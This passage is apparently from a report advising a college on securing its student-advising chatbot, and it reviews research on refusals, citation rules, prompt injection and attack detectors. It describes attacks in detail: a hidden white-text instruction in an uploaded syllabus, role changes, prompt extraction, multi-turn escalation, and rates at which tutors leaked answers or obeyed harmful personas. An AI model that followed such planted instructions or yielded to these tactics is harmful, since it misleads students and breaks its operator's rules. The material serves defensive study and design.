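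Calder can't copy a threshold from another university. Carolina Guide and JAMN Bot use different embedding models, and one model may give unrelated texts a similarity of 0.1 where another gives them 0.5. Calder should record the highest similarity for each question in a sample of legitimate questions and a sample of off-topic ones. If every legitimate question scored above 0.65 and every off-topic one below 0.55, a threshold of 0.6 would separate them. If the two ranges overlapped, any threshold would block some legitimate questions or let some off-topic ones through.

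Since the threshold did nothing, JAMN Bot's model had to recognise unanswerable questions itself. Three people gave its replies to 43 questions two scores from 0 to 2, one for support from the documents and one for correctness. The averages were 1.63 and 1.24. For adversarial and out-of-scope questions, they were 1.39 and 1.21. A filter for suspicious word patterns blocked the four most direct attacks before the search, but the researchers acknowledge that it can miss a paraphrased attack.

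JAMN Bot runs on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that a university can host itself. Farinas and colleagues gave the same passages to seven models, from a 1B version of Llama to GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.4 score the replies. Five of the seven, including GPT-5.4, did worst on the adversarial and out-of-scope questions. A better model helped overall, but the chatbot still needed a working refusal rule.

The search was part of the problem because, on two questions in this category, it failed to return the privacy policy that covered the request. Without that policy, an assistant can still refuse, but it can't properly explain why.

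A threshold can't stop the statistics student's mixed message either, because its part about the deadline closely matches the withdrawal policy. The assistant then has to keep the solutions out of its answer.

### What a citation can and can't prove

Carolina Guide must cite at least one source in every substantive answer. If it can't, it refuses or refers the question to an adviser. To test this rule, Torkian and Zhou ran 60 questions with three different requirements, and two annotators reviewed 20 answers from each version.

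| Minimum number of citations | Questions refused (%) | Reviewed answers with unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 2 of 20 |
| One | 6.7 | 0 of 20 |
| Three | 10.0 | 0 of 20 |

The result favours the one-citation rule, but only weakly. If the rule had no effect, a split at least as uneven as two errors against zero would occur about half the time (p = 0.49). Zero errors in 20 answers is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 14% at the 95% confidence level. However, the rule added only one refusal in 60 questions, and it gives the student a citation to check.

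The minimum applies only to the number of citations, so a reply can meet it even if its sources don't support the answer. A reply with three claims and one source would pass, and so might one that solved the statistics problems and cited the withdrawal policy for the deadline. Calder could add a stricter rule in code, such as requiring every date and fee in an answer to appear in a cited passage. That would catch a wrong deadline, but catching a statistics solution would require checking the content of the draft.

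Checking the chatbot's draft answer may catch disguised requests that checking the student's message would miss. For example, a student can describe homework as part of a decision about dropping the course, but the draft still contains worked solutions. Carolina Guide's policy check could catch such requests, although the researchers didn't test it on them.

They did test the system's refusals on 30 questions.

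| Type of question | Result |
|---|---|
| Course recommendations | 5 of 5 refused |
| Speculation | 4 of 5 refused |
| Personal information | 3 of 3 refused |
| Question about another campus | 0 of 1 refused |
| **All unsafe questions counted** | **12 of 14 refused** |
| Harmless questions | 14 of 15 answered |
| Out of scope, with no matching content | 1 question, excluded |

The researchers excluded the last question because the search found nothing to answer it with, so the guardrail didn't cause the refusal. The result is the same for a student, and in this one case the limit on sources worked as it should.

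If the harmless question counts as a false positive, precision is 12 ÷ 13, or about 92%, and recall is 12 ÷ 14, or about 86%, though these counts are small. Each question was a single message, and the researchers did not test prompt injection or attacks spread over several turns. They ran all their experiments with GPT-4o mini, although the system they describe uses GPT-4 Turbo to write its answers. The results are therefore evidence of how the system handles ordinary forbidden questions, but give very little evidence of how it would handle a student who keeps trying.

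The most instructive failure came on a question about the university's Aiken campus. The search returned policy from the Columbia campus, and the policy check didn't flag it. Under the one-citation rule, a student would have received a real source for the wrong campus. Such an answer may be more dangerous than one without a source, because the link makes it look reliable.

Calder has the same problem if its rules differ between undergraduates and graduates, or between students who enrolled in different years. The remedy is to label every document with the student groups it covers and filter by those labels before the search. Carolina Guide already does this by department. If the software has no record of which group a student belongs to, the assistant can ask.

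A language model could also check whether each cited passage supports the answer, but it might be too lenient. When GPT-5.4 and people scored the same JAMN Bot answers for correctness, GPT-5.4 gave an average of 1.44 and people gave 1.24. Their agreement on individual answers was slight. Calder should compare an automatic checker's judgements with those of its own staff before relying on the checker.

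### An adviser approves each draft

A person can catch some mistakes that no fixed rule covers. *Scaling Advising* (Blackwell and Shirkey, 2026) describes a system at the University of South Carolina that passes only high-risk requests to human advisers. AdvisorX, from Jiang and colleagues at Tufts University, sends every draft to an adviser.

AdvisorX first rewrites a follow-up message as a complete question and filters out off-topic questions so that advisers don't have to review them. It then gathers information in a loop. In each round, a language model decides what is still missing and whether to search the university's documents, query a course database, search the web, or ask the student. A separate step checks the draft for invented claims and missing citations.

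The adviser receives the draft with a one-line summary, its sources and, where necessary, a private note about missing information. The adviser can edit the draft before sending it. This strictly limits what the assistant can say to students, because nothing in the draft reaches them until the adviser sends it.

AdvisorX also builds a profile of each student from what they write in the chat. This helps with personal questions, but a student may leave something out or claim to have passed a prerequisite that they failed. Advisers can see when the system last updated the profile, but some still worried that the drafts relied on it too much. For signed-in students, Calder can get completed courses from the records system instead of relying on what the student says.

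The eight advisers in Jiang and colleagues' study all reviewed drafts for the same four questions and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to leave each kind of question to the system.

| Question | Average willingness |
|---|---|
| The documents answer it directly | 4.12 |
| No source answers it | 3.88 |
| It depends on the student's own information | 3.62 |
| The answer takes interpretation, for a student who may fail a course | 2.88 |

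When no source answered the question, the system wrote a cautious draft and flagged the missing information. The advisers preferred a plain refusal, because a student might misread a guess. Some also rated hedged wording such as "may" as incorrect. The advisers' preference supports how Carolina Guide and JAMN Bot were meant to respond when the search finds nothing useful.

Five of the eight advisers rated AdvisorX 4 out of 5 for usefulness, and the other three were neutral. These ratings are opinions of drafts for invented situations. The researchers didn't plant errors to see how many the advisers would catch, so an adviser's approval may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Participants in the Stevens Institute experiment missed most of the planted errors. Advisers probably know the rules better than those participants knew statistics, but advisers also get tired.

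Review takes time as well. One adviser said that if every response needed checking, the system "didn't help me at all". Jiang and colleagues suggest sending routine answers with a direct source straight to students and having advisers review only the rest. At 5,000 messages a month and two minutes per review, checking everything would take Calder's advisers about 167 hours. If 40% of the messages were routine, the selective approach would save 67 of those hours, but any error in a routine answer would reach the student without an adviser having seen it.

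### Instructions hidden in web pages and uploads

AdvisorX searches the web when the university's own documents don't cover a question. Another advising chatbot that Jiang and colleagues describe, Advisor SeaHawk, lets students upload their academic records. Both features bring in text that the university didn't write, which can carry an indirect prompt injection.

Suppose an applicant uploads a syllabus from another college and asks Ask Calder whether the course will count towards a degree. The file contains an instruction to report the course as equivalent, written in white text on a white background, where a person reading the page won't notice it. The software extracts all the text and gives it to the model along with the system prompt and the question. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it will falsely assure the applicant that the course counts.

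The attacker may be someone other than the person chatting. A company that sells essays could put an instruction on a web page about study skills, hoping that advising assistants will find the page and recommend the company. The student who asked the question wouldn't know why the assistant recommended it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C explains why this is hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an older attack, somebody types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can stop it by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation between Calder's instructions and a stranger's file. David C thinks prompt injection may never have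 a complete fix, and advises developers to reduce both its likelihood and the damage it can do.

Using trusted sources makes a chatbot less likely to retrieve hidden instructions. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) consider a furniture shop's chatbot that answers from the company's own documents. They judge the risk of a hidden instruction in those documents to be low, partly because the company could trace the instruction to an employee. They still suggest screening a collection that is too large for staff to read. For Calder, the registrar's pages would be trusted sources, but the whole university website might not be, since it could include student clubs' pages and public comments.

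Marking the boundaries of outside text also helps. The software can put labels around an uploaded syllabus and tell the model that everything between them is information to read, not instructions to follow. David C cites work at Microsoft that found this kind of marking made injection harder. But the labels are only text, and the model can still follow an instruction between them.

Limiting what happens after the model reads the text is more reliable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once a model has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any harmful action. The table applies their main designs to Calder.

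| Design | How Calder could use it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed choice of actions | The model chooses from a list, such as "link to the withdrawal form" or "offer an appointment", and never reads the result | It may choose the wrong item, and unforeseen requests fail |
| Plan before reading | The model commits to a list of steps before it opens the file, and the software blocks any others | The file can still change what a permitted step produces |
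| Separate readers | A separate copy of the model reads each file and returns only a yes, a no or a number | A file can falsify the result about itself |
| Two models | One model reads the file but can't use tools, and the other uses tools but never reads the file | False information from the file can still reach the student |
| Removing the message | The software turns the student's question into a search, then deletes the question before the model writes the reply | The student can still influence what the software searches for |

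Calder could use two models to process the uploaded syllabus. The first reads the file and fills in a short form with the college, course code and number of credits. An ordinary program checks that the course code has the right format and the number of credits is plausible. The second model receives only the completed form and looks up the course in Calder's published table of equivalents. Hidden text in the syllabus might make the first model report four credits instead of three, but it couldn't add an entry to the table.

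With this design, if the course isn't in the table, the assistant can't compare the two syllabuses and has to refer the applicant to a person. That loss of flexibility seems reasonable, since a wrong answer about transfer credit could set the applicant back a term.

The chatbot's answers also need limits. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a manipulated chatbot could put private data into a web link, which would send the data to an attacker when the student clicked it. An image can send data without a click because the browser fetches it automatically. Calder's software can remove every image and every link that doesn't lead to an approved site before it displays an answer.

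### Letting the records system decide who may see what

In the portal, Ask Calder can tell students about their own enrolment, so it needs access to some records. How safe that access is depends on where the software checks permission.

In an unsafe design, the assistant has its own account that can read every record, and the system prompt instructs the model to fetch only the current student's. A student then claims to work for the registrar and gives a roommate's student number. If the model accepts the claim, it requests the roommate's grades. The records system returns them because the request comes from an account with full access.

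Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its high privileges on behalf of somebody who has none. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies.

In a safer design, the model never gets to choose whose record it reads:

1. The student signs in, and the portal creates a temporary credential for that student.
2. The model can request "my enrolment", but the request has no field for a name or student number.
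3. The software attaches the credential, which the model never sees.
4. The records system takes the student's identity from the credential and returns only that student's enrolment.

The false claim about the registrar's office now makes no difference, because the model has no way to request the roommate's record even if it treats the claim as true. A real member of the registrar's staff would sign in with a staff account and use the staff system.

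Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. Ask Calder needs to read a student's current courses, but it doesn't need to change anything. It also doesn't need the student's home address, disciplinary history or bank details, so the records system can leave them out of its reply.

David C also quotes a simple rule from a discussion between two software developers: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If A is what Calder allows the assistant to do, U is what the signed-in user may do, and D is what the author of any document in the conversation may do, the rule amounts to:

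Permitted actions = A ∩ U ∩ D

When a student asks about the registrar's own policy, D doesn't restrict anything the student could do. If the conversation includes a page from the open web, the assistant shouldn't have access to student records, because the page's unknown author has no right to see them. Calder could follow this rule by handling uploads and web searches in a separate conversation with no link to the records system.

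National guidance is even stricter. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and agencies from Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, covers AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. It advises organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this could rule out access to enrolment records. Ask Calder is a mild case because it makes one limited request when a student asks for it. Even so, Calder would be wise to start without records, as Carolina Guide does, and add enrolment records only after testing the permissions.

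The NCSC issued further interim advice in August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions that nobody had authorised. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model. It recommended giving each agent a separate identity and short-lived credentials, and using software to block any network connection that staff have not approved. It also recommended keeping logs and being able to stop an agent immediately. A small college could do most of this without AI expertise, because these are ordinary security measures.

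### Confirmation before an action

Reading the wrong record breaches someone's privacy, but a wrong action can be harder to undo. Suppose Calder later lets its assistant drop courses. A student writes, "Maybe I should just drop Chemistry," and the model treats this as a request. No one has attacked the system, and the records system would allow the drop because the student has the right to make it.

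Before the portal changes anything, it should show the student the course, the date, any fee and the effect on the transcript, and require the student to press a button to confirm. The portal's own code should generate this text from the records system's data, because a manipulated model could describe one action and carry out another.

Confirmation prompts work less well when people see them too often. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded users may approve unsafe actions. Calder should require confirmation only for changes to a record, and let the assistant fetch a deadline or open a form without asking.

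A confirmation button should not be the only safeguard for a student who wants to withdraw from everything and sees no point in anything, because that student may well press it. Calder could exclude full withdrawal from the assistant's permitted actions, so that the request always goes to a person.

### Why the system prompt should contain no secrets

Some students will try to make Ask Calder reveal its system prompt, and Calder should assume that one of them will succeed. OWASP, a software security non-profit, advises developers in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* not to treat the prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Students can work out many of the prompt's rules anyway by seeing which questions the assistant refuses.

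Training a model not to reveal secrets helps, but not enough. The trained GPT-5-Mini revealed its secret maths answer in about 1% of attempts. Even at that rate, if 50 students each made one independent attempt, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of them would get the answer, and that student could share it with the whole class.

A leaked prompt does little harm if it contains only rules that Calder would be happy to explain, but serious harm if it contains a database password or a code word that makes the assistant treat the user as staff. Unpublished policy is a less obvious danger. If the prompt mentioned that the registrar usually accepts late drops up to five days after the deadline, students who extracted the prompt would learn of a concession that others didn't know about.

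OWASP argues that putting a password or code word in the prompt is a bigger problem than the leak itself. A password shouldn't be there at all, and a code word makes access depend on the model when the records system should control it. OWASP also recommends separate agents for tasks that need different levels of access. Calder could therefore run one assistant for the public admissions page, with no connection to student records, and another for the portal. Before launching either, staff could move anything they wouldn't publish on the university's website out of its system prompt.

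## Detecting manipulation in student messages

Limits on which records Ask Calder can access stop it from revealing a roommate's grades even when a student has fooled the model, but they don't stop a student from persuading the chatbot to solve statistics problems or promise in writing that a late drop will be allowed. An attack detector checks each message for signs of manipulation, whatever its subject, and can block it before it reaches the main model.

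Sunil and Thakkar (2025) report in *SocraticAI* that some students using their computer-science tutor tried to get around its reflection questions or reworded requests for solutions that the tutor would not give.

### What the attacks are for

Maiorano sorts attacks on a programming tutor into six families. The table merges two of them, unusual output formats and encoded text, because both hide a request from the guardrail.

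| Family | Aim | Weakness it exposes | What a student might want from Calder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overriding instructions | Make the model discard the operator's rules | The rules and the message share one text | Solutions to graded problems |
| Changing the assistant's role | Give the model an identity that the rules supposedly don't cover | Models readily play a part | Approval from a pretend registrar |
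| Obscuring the request | Get a request past the guardrail in a form the model can still interpret | The guardrail and the model process text differently | Anything a filter would block |
| Extracting the prompt | Obtain the hidden instructions | The model can repeat text it has received | Clues for a better attack |
| Escalating over several turns | Win small concessions, then ask for more | Many checks judge one message at a time | A written promise of a late drop |

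A disguised off-topic query can succeed because it looks like an ordinary advising question. False claims of permission are also hard to classify. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (2026) tests its tutor with a simulated student who claims that a teaching assistant has approved the request. In advising, many students truthfully report that an adviser has approved something, and no detector can tell from the text alone which claims are false.

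Blunt commands are the easiest attacks to spot, but other attacks may work better. *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* (Zhao, Knežević and Käser, 2026) tested six kinds of message on tutors that had the answers to maths problems and instructions to withhold them. Invented reasons why the tutor should give the answer worked best, succeeding in 74% of conversations on average, while emotional pressure worked least often, at 47%.

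Screening for emotional pressure is dangerous in an advising assistant, because a detector that treats distress as a tactic could flag the student who wants to withdraw from everything. Calder should leave emotional language out of its attack rules. Taking distress at face value does little harm even when it is faked, because the student gets a referral to a person and no statistics solutions.

### Three ways to judge a single message

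A pattern filter compares each message with a list of suspicious wordings. It is almost instant and always gives the same result for the same message, but it misses any wording that nobody has listed and flags innocent messages that contain a listed one. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, for example, quotes a cybersecurity student who asked, "how does sql injection work?" At Calder, the word "override" would cause false alarms, because many universities use it for permission to take a course without the prerequisite.

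A trained classifier instead learns from labelled examples. Prompt Guard 2, a small model from Meta, labels each text as malicious or benign. Meta's developer page *Prompt Guard* lists prompt injections and jailbreaks as its targets. Microsoft's catalogue page for the previous version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, lists ordinary web text, normal requests to language models, known attacks and invented ones among the training data. A polite request for graded solutions resembles the normal requests more than the attacks, so such a classifier may well let it through.

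A language model can also judge whether a message is manipulative, as it can for relevance, but its verdict depends on the question it is asked. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) uses four such judges, each told to answer only "safe" or "unsafe". That wording suits dangerous requests, but a judge could reasonably call a statistics problem safe. Calder's judge would need instructions to look for attempts to change the assistant's rules or role, along with examples of honest messages about overrides and approvals.

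### A test on a programming tutor

Maiorano compared all three designs on the same 480 messages, of which 369 were attacks and 111 were legitimate requests for hints, explanations and help with debugging. All of them concern a programming tutor rather than student advising. They were written with the help of a language model, in English and Brazilian Portuguese, based on imagined students and situations, and Maiorano reviewed them by hand.

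Maiorano's own defence has four layers:

1. Thirty patterns catch known attack wordings and requests for complete solutions.
2. After the model has replied, a check confirms that the output has the expected format and contains no suspicious web code.
3. Markers separate the student's text from the instructions, and the software looks for attempts to break out of them.
4. A session monitor looks for repeated blocks and rapid messages.

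The third layer runs before the model replies and the second runs after, so the layers don't run in the order listed. The fourth layer blocked nothing in the test because each message was standalone.

The comparison includes Prompt Guard 2 and NeMo Guardrails, an NVIDIA toolkit for adding checks around a model. In this test, NeMo used GPT-4.1 as its judge.

| Defence | Attacks that passed (%) | Legitimate questions flagged (%) | Average delay (milliseconds) | Delay exceeded by 5% of messages (milliseconds) | Service fees per 1,000 messages |
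|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Pattern filter alone | 69.65 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.04 | $0 |
| Maiorano's four layers | 46.34 | 0 | 2.50 | 4.10 | $0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 38.48 | 3.60 | 74.41 | 86.10 | $0 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0 | 16.22 | 1,470.61 | 4,748.63 | $12.50 |

The fees leave out the cost of the university's own computers, which would run everything except NeMo's judge.

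Adding the other layers to the pattern filter raised the number of blocked attacks from 112 to 198, far more than chance would explain. NeMo blocked every attack, but it also flagged 18 of the 111 legitimate questions. If Ask Calder received 4,950 legitimate messages in a month, NeMo would flag about 800 of them at that rate, and Prompt Guard would flag about 180 at its own rate.

NeMo wrongly flagged six of the 21 legitimate questions from imagined beginners, but only one of the 22 from people posing as security testers. These numbers are small, but they suggest a danger, because beginners have the least practice at phrasing a question and may be the quickest to give up when a chatbot turns them away.

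### Different settings change the ranking

Maiorano concludes that the four-layer defence offers a good balance and describes it as the only option with no false alarms and a delay under three milliseconds. In fact, the pattern filter alone also meets both conditions, though it lets through many more attacks. Maiorano also tested Prompt Guard and NeMo with changed settings, and those results make the four layers look much less attractive.

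| Defence and setting | Attacks that passed (%) | Legitimate questions flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's four layers | 46.3 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.01 | 36.0 | 3.6 |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.031 (main comparison) | 38.5 | 3.6 |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.05 | 40.7 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.50 | 56.1 | 0 |
| Prompt Guard, threshold 0.99 | 65.3 | 0 |
| NeMo, strict or balanced | 0 | 16.2 |
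| NeMo, permissive | 2.4 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.05, Prompt Guard flagged no legitimate questions and let through 150 attacks (40.7%), compared with 171 (46.3%) for the four layers. Prompt Guard took longer, but nobody using a chatbot would notice a delay of 74 milliseconds. These results, from the paper's own table, contradict its claim that no threshold lets Prompt Guard match the four layers' bypass rate without false alarms while keeping the delay low.

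Prompt Guard's lead is modest, though, and could partly be luck. Maiorano reports no significance test for this pair, and the 0.05 threshold stands out only in hindsight. The earlier threshold of 0.031 was chosen on a separate set of messages to keep the false positive rate at or below 1%, but the rate on the test messages was 3.6%. The separate set probably contained fewer than 30 legitimate questions, which is too few to set a threshold reliably.

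NeMo's permissive setting did far better than either, letting through nine of the 369 attacks and flagging no legitimate questions. It added an average delay of about 1.7 seconds and a fee for each call to the judge. Maiorano recommends this setting only to institutions that can accept the delay and pay the fees.

Calder can probably afford a language-model judge. At the main comparison's rate of $12.50 per 1,000 messages, 5,000 messages a month would cost $62.50, though Maiorano doesn't price the permissive setting separately. The software could also run the judge while the main model writes its draft, and hold the draft until the judge finishes, so the student would wait only as long as the slower of the two takes. On this evidence, Calder should first try a language-model judge with a cautious setting, and put a pattern filter in front of it if cost becomes a problem.

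NeMo's actual false positive rate, like that of the four layers, could be as high as about 2.7%. Its judge also ran through Microsoft's Azure service, which has its own content filter that rejects some messages. If those rejections were counted as blocks, some of the blocks credited to NeMo came from the filter.

### The gap between English and Portuguese

The four layers let through 25.1% of English attacks and 73.5% of Portuguese ones. Together with the overall rate, these percentages imply that 52 of 207 English attacks and 119 of 162 Portuguese attacks got through.

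| Attack family | English attacks that passed (%) | Portuguese attacks that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the role | 0 | 100 |
| Overriding instructions | 0 | 55.6 |
| Unusual output format | 0 | 43.3 |
| Extracting the prompt | 52.9 | 100 |
| Escalating over several turns | 52.0 | 100 |
| Encoded or altered text | 60.0 | 41.7 |

The defence stopped every English attack in three families. Its patterns fit those attacks well, perhaps because the same person wrote the patterns and reviewed the messages. The list had gaps in Portuguese, where Maiorano found no matching rule for 34% of the attack patterns. Unexpected accents contributed to 12% of the Portuguese bypasses, and 22% of the Portuguese messages were literal translations that kept the meaning of an English attack but not its word order.

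For a university with applicants from many countries, the language in which detection works worst matters most. A student who wants to manipulate Ask Calder can write in any language the main model understands, and free translation tools make this easy even for someone who speaks only English. Averaging detection results across languages would therefore overstate the assistant's safety against anyone willing to switch.

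A classifier can also wrongly flag honest students' harmless messages. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an early classifier whose developers had translated only the harmful training messages. It learned to associate non-Latin scripts with harm, and it flagged the Chinese sentence for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence. To correct this, the developers included balanced numbers of harmful and harmless messages in every language.

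Calder could instead use a classifier that already covers several languages, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2 86M. Its official model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, puts the number at eight, and dtx's testing guide, *Llama Prompt Guards*, lists them as English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. That leaves out applicants who write in Chinese or Arabic. Maiorano's benchmark doesn't break down Prompt Guard's or NeMo's results by language, so it can't show whether either closes the gap.

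Another approach is to translate every message into English before checking it. *Sentra-Guard* (2025) does this and reports detection rates above 94% in English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, with false positives below 2.1%. These figures come from the system's developers. Translation could also remove odd spelling that would have revealed an attack, or make a harmless idiom look suspicious.

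Calder needs the same messages in each language to find out how much language matters. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* uses 60 messages, half of them attacks, translated into ten languages and checked by hand. Calder could translate 60 of its own messages and have fluent staff or students check the translations. If a detector flagged an English message but passed the Hindi version, the subject of the message couldn't explain the difference.

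### Messages that pass but do no harm

Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that the four layers missed to a GPT-4.1 tutor with its own system prompt. The provider's content filter stopped 71 before they reached the tutor. The tutor refused or redirected the other 100, and none of its replies contained any code or part of a solution.

The difference between an attempt and a success also makes figures from different studies hard to compare. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some conversation datasets count every attempted jailbreak, while others count only those that produced forbidden content, so a detector could do well by one definition and badly by the other.

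Maiorano warns that the result depends on having both the provider's filter and the tutor's prompt, so a university that removed either would be taking a new risk. Maiorano also warns that the software that graded the replies looked for fixed patterns, so it could have missed a subtle leak.

Maiorano didn't send the tutor the 198 attacks that the four layers had blocked. The tutor might have refused those too, in which case the guardrail prevented no harm. A fairer test would send all 369 attacks to the tutor with and without the guardrail, and count the harmful replies each time. Calder should run its own test this way before it pays for a detector.

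### From a tutor to an advising desk

The same families of attack should carry over to advising assistants, since a student can try to change an advising assistant's role as easily as a tutor's. A language-model judge should also still catch more attacks than a list of patterns does, but take longer. The exact rates probably won't carry over.

Some of Maiorano's defences rely on the tutor teaching programming. The first layer looks for requests for complete code, which few students send to an advising desk. The second checks for programming exercises in a fixed format, with separate fields for faulty and corrected code. Ask Calder writes ordinary prose, so most of that check would not apply to it. With the pattern filter alone, 69.65% of the attacks got through.

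Harmful replies from an advising chatbot are also harder to detect automatically. A program can recognise a block of code fairly easily, but a promise that the registrar will accept a late drop is an ordinary English sentence, and the same words could appear in an accurate answer about policy. Maiorano's severity scale, which runs from partial to complete solutions, does not cover false promises or leaked grades.

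False alarms are the least certain part, because the 111 legitimate messages include nothing about prerequisite overrides, withdrawals or an adviser's approval, and Maiorano refined the patterns to avoid flagging typical tutoring questions. Calder would need to collect its own honest messages that could be mistaken for attacks. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* treats blocking honest students as a worse error than missing an attack. That seems right for an advising desk too, since giving a student a chilli recipe costs the university a few cents, but a student who can't get an answer about a deadline may miss it.

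Maiorano lists other limits. The messages are synthetic, and real students may write quite differently. The test covered single messages in one subject and two languages, and no students or teachers used the system. Maiorano repeated the test with ten newly generated sets of messages and found the same ranking, but all ten came from the same generator.

### Watching the whole conversation

A student who wants a late drop might ask how exceptions work, then what a strong case looks like, and then whether their own case is strong. Each question is reasonable. In the fourth message, the student asks for written confirmation from Ask Calder that the registrar will approve the drop. A check applied to one message at a time has nothing to flag in the first three messages and might miss the fourth.

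A session monitor keeps a score for the conversation. Averaging the messages' scores might seem the obvious method, but Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, shows why it fails. If every message scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the student persists, and never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll's formula adds to the score instead:

Score = highest message score + 0.45 × share of messages that match a pattern + 0.15 × (kinds of pattern matched − 1) + any bonuses

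The score can't exceed 1, and if nothing matches, the third term is zero. Suppose one of four messages scores 0.5 and the others score 0. The total is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.61, so the conversation continues. If all four score 0.5 for the same kind of pattern, the total is 0.95 and the software blocks the request.

Corll tested the formula on 10,066 harmless conversations and 588 artificial attack conversations, assembled from sentences in a collection of known attacks. The formula caught 90.8% of the attacks and flagged 1.20% of the harmless conversations. Corll reports tuning the formula on separate conversations, but the chart of the tuning results shows the same totals for both types. If those are the same conversations, the results probably overstate the formula's accuracy slightly.

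The formula caught none of the attacks in two other collections, where the attackers used innocent wording throughout. Its message scores come from a pattern filter, and these messages contained none of the patterns it looks for. The late-drop conversation would get past it for the same reason.

One bonus in Corll's formula could block students who are only repeating a question. It adds 0.7 when at least three successive pairs of messages are very similar, which is enough to block a conversation that has matched no attack pattern. The rule is meant to catch people who retry an attack with small changes, but a student who pastes the same long question four times because Ask Calder keeps misunderstanding it would also trigger the bonus. That student needs help from a person, and Calder could use the same signal to offer it.

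Other monitors try to follow the meaning of a conversation. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, track three signals:

- how far the conversation has moved from its original purpose
- how much sensitive information has built up over the replies
- whether the assistant is refusing less often than before

The second signal could help Calder detect someone gathering facts about another person one question at a time. The first is less suitable because a student who starts with Chemistry 110 may move on to tuition fees, transfer credit and graduation dates within ten minutes, for good reasons.

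Combining the three signals with fixed weights worked poorly. On the researchers' reworded test conversations, the ROC-AUC was about 0.60, where guessing would give 0.50. A small model trained only on synthetic conversations did much better, scoring 0.919 on a set that combined attacks written by people with real harmless chats. Qwen3Guard, an open model that reads the whole conversation, scored 0.997 on the same set, while Llama Guard 3, another open model, scored only 0.695. A university could therefore test an existing guard model before building its own monitor.

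Mishra and colleagues also found a flaw in an older collection. Every attack in it had three user messages and every harmless conversation had one, so a program that only counted messages would have scored perfectly. In their own test, attacks and harmless conversations all have eight user messages. If Calder builds a test from its own transcripts, it should check that the attacks can't be identified by length alone.

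### Students who keep persuading

Zhao and colleagues show how persistence affects a tutor with no session monitor. They first had a language model play a student trying to extract an answer. The simulated student was a poor attacker and often solved the problem itself. The three main tutors gave it the answer in only 4% to 14% of conversations.

They then trained the simulated student on conversations that mixed all six kinds of attack. The table shows how often the tutors gave this stronger attacker the answer, with no defence and with two simple ones.

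| Tutor model | No defence (%) | Second model checks each reply (%) | Tutor reasons before replying (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 34 | 6 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 61 | 38 |

In one design, a second model checked each of the tutor's drafts for the answer, and if it found the answer, a third model rewrote the draft. In the other design, the tutor first had to write how it would help the student without revealing the answer. Both defences worked very well for two of the tutors but left the weakest one vulnerable.

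Although TutorRL-7B was trained for tutoring, it gave away the answer in 83% of conversations with the stronger attacker. GPT-5 withheld direct answers much more reliably but sometimes gave hints that revealed too much.

The figures are hard to apply to Calder because these tutors had the correct answer in their instructions and the simulated students could keep asking for many turns. Ask Calder wouldn't have the solution to a student's statistics problem, although a capable model could work it out. The finding that checking the draft helps against persuasion as well as disguised requests should still carry over.

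### Personas that justify bad behaviour

Changing a model's role can be subtler than telling it that the rules no longer apply. *EduGuardBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, tests language models in the role of a teacher. It gives the model a professional identity and a well-meaning but mistaken belief that makes a harmful request seem justified, then presents a request from a student.

The test has 801 such pairs, in English and Chinese. Of these, 676 concern general harms, such as health risks, and 125 concern academic misconduct, including ghostwriting, invented data and cheating in exams. The test covered 14 models, and an attack counted as successful if the reply gave the student real help.

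Five models failed on more than 70% of the prompts, eight on 40% to 70%, and only one, Claude 3.7, on fewer than 40%. Prompts about academic misconduct succeeded most often. Bigger models weren't always safer. In one family, the 8-billion-parameter version failed on 60.4% of prompts, the 32-billion version on 75.2%, and the 235-billion version on 70.0%.

*EduGuardBench* also graded the refusals. The best kind explained the real risk or the principle at stake, and Claude 3.7 gave such a reply 64.5% of the time, compared with 14.5% for DeepSeek-V3. The paper presents this as a strong link between safety and good teaching. The percentages seem to be shares of all replies. If so, part of the link exists because a model that complies with most requests has few refusals to explain.

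DeepSeek-V3 also judged every reply, including its own. Its verdicts closely matched human verdicts on 200 examples, but it may still have judged its own replies more leniently. All 14 models are now old.

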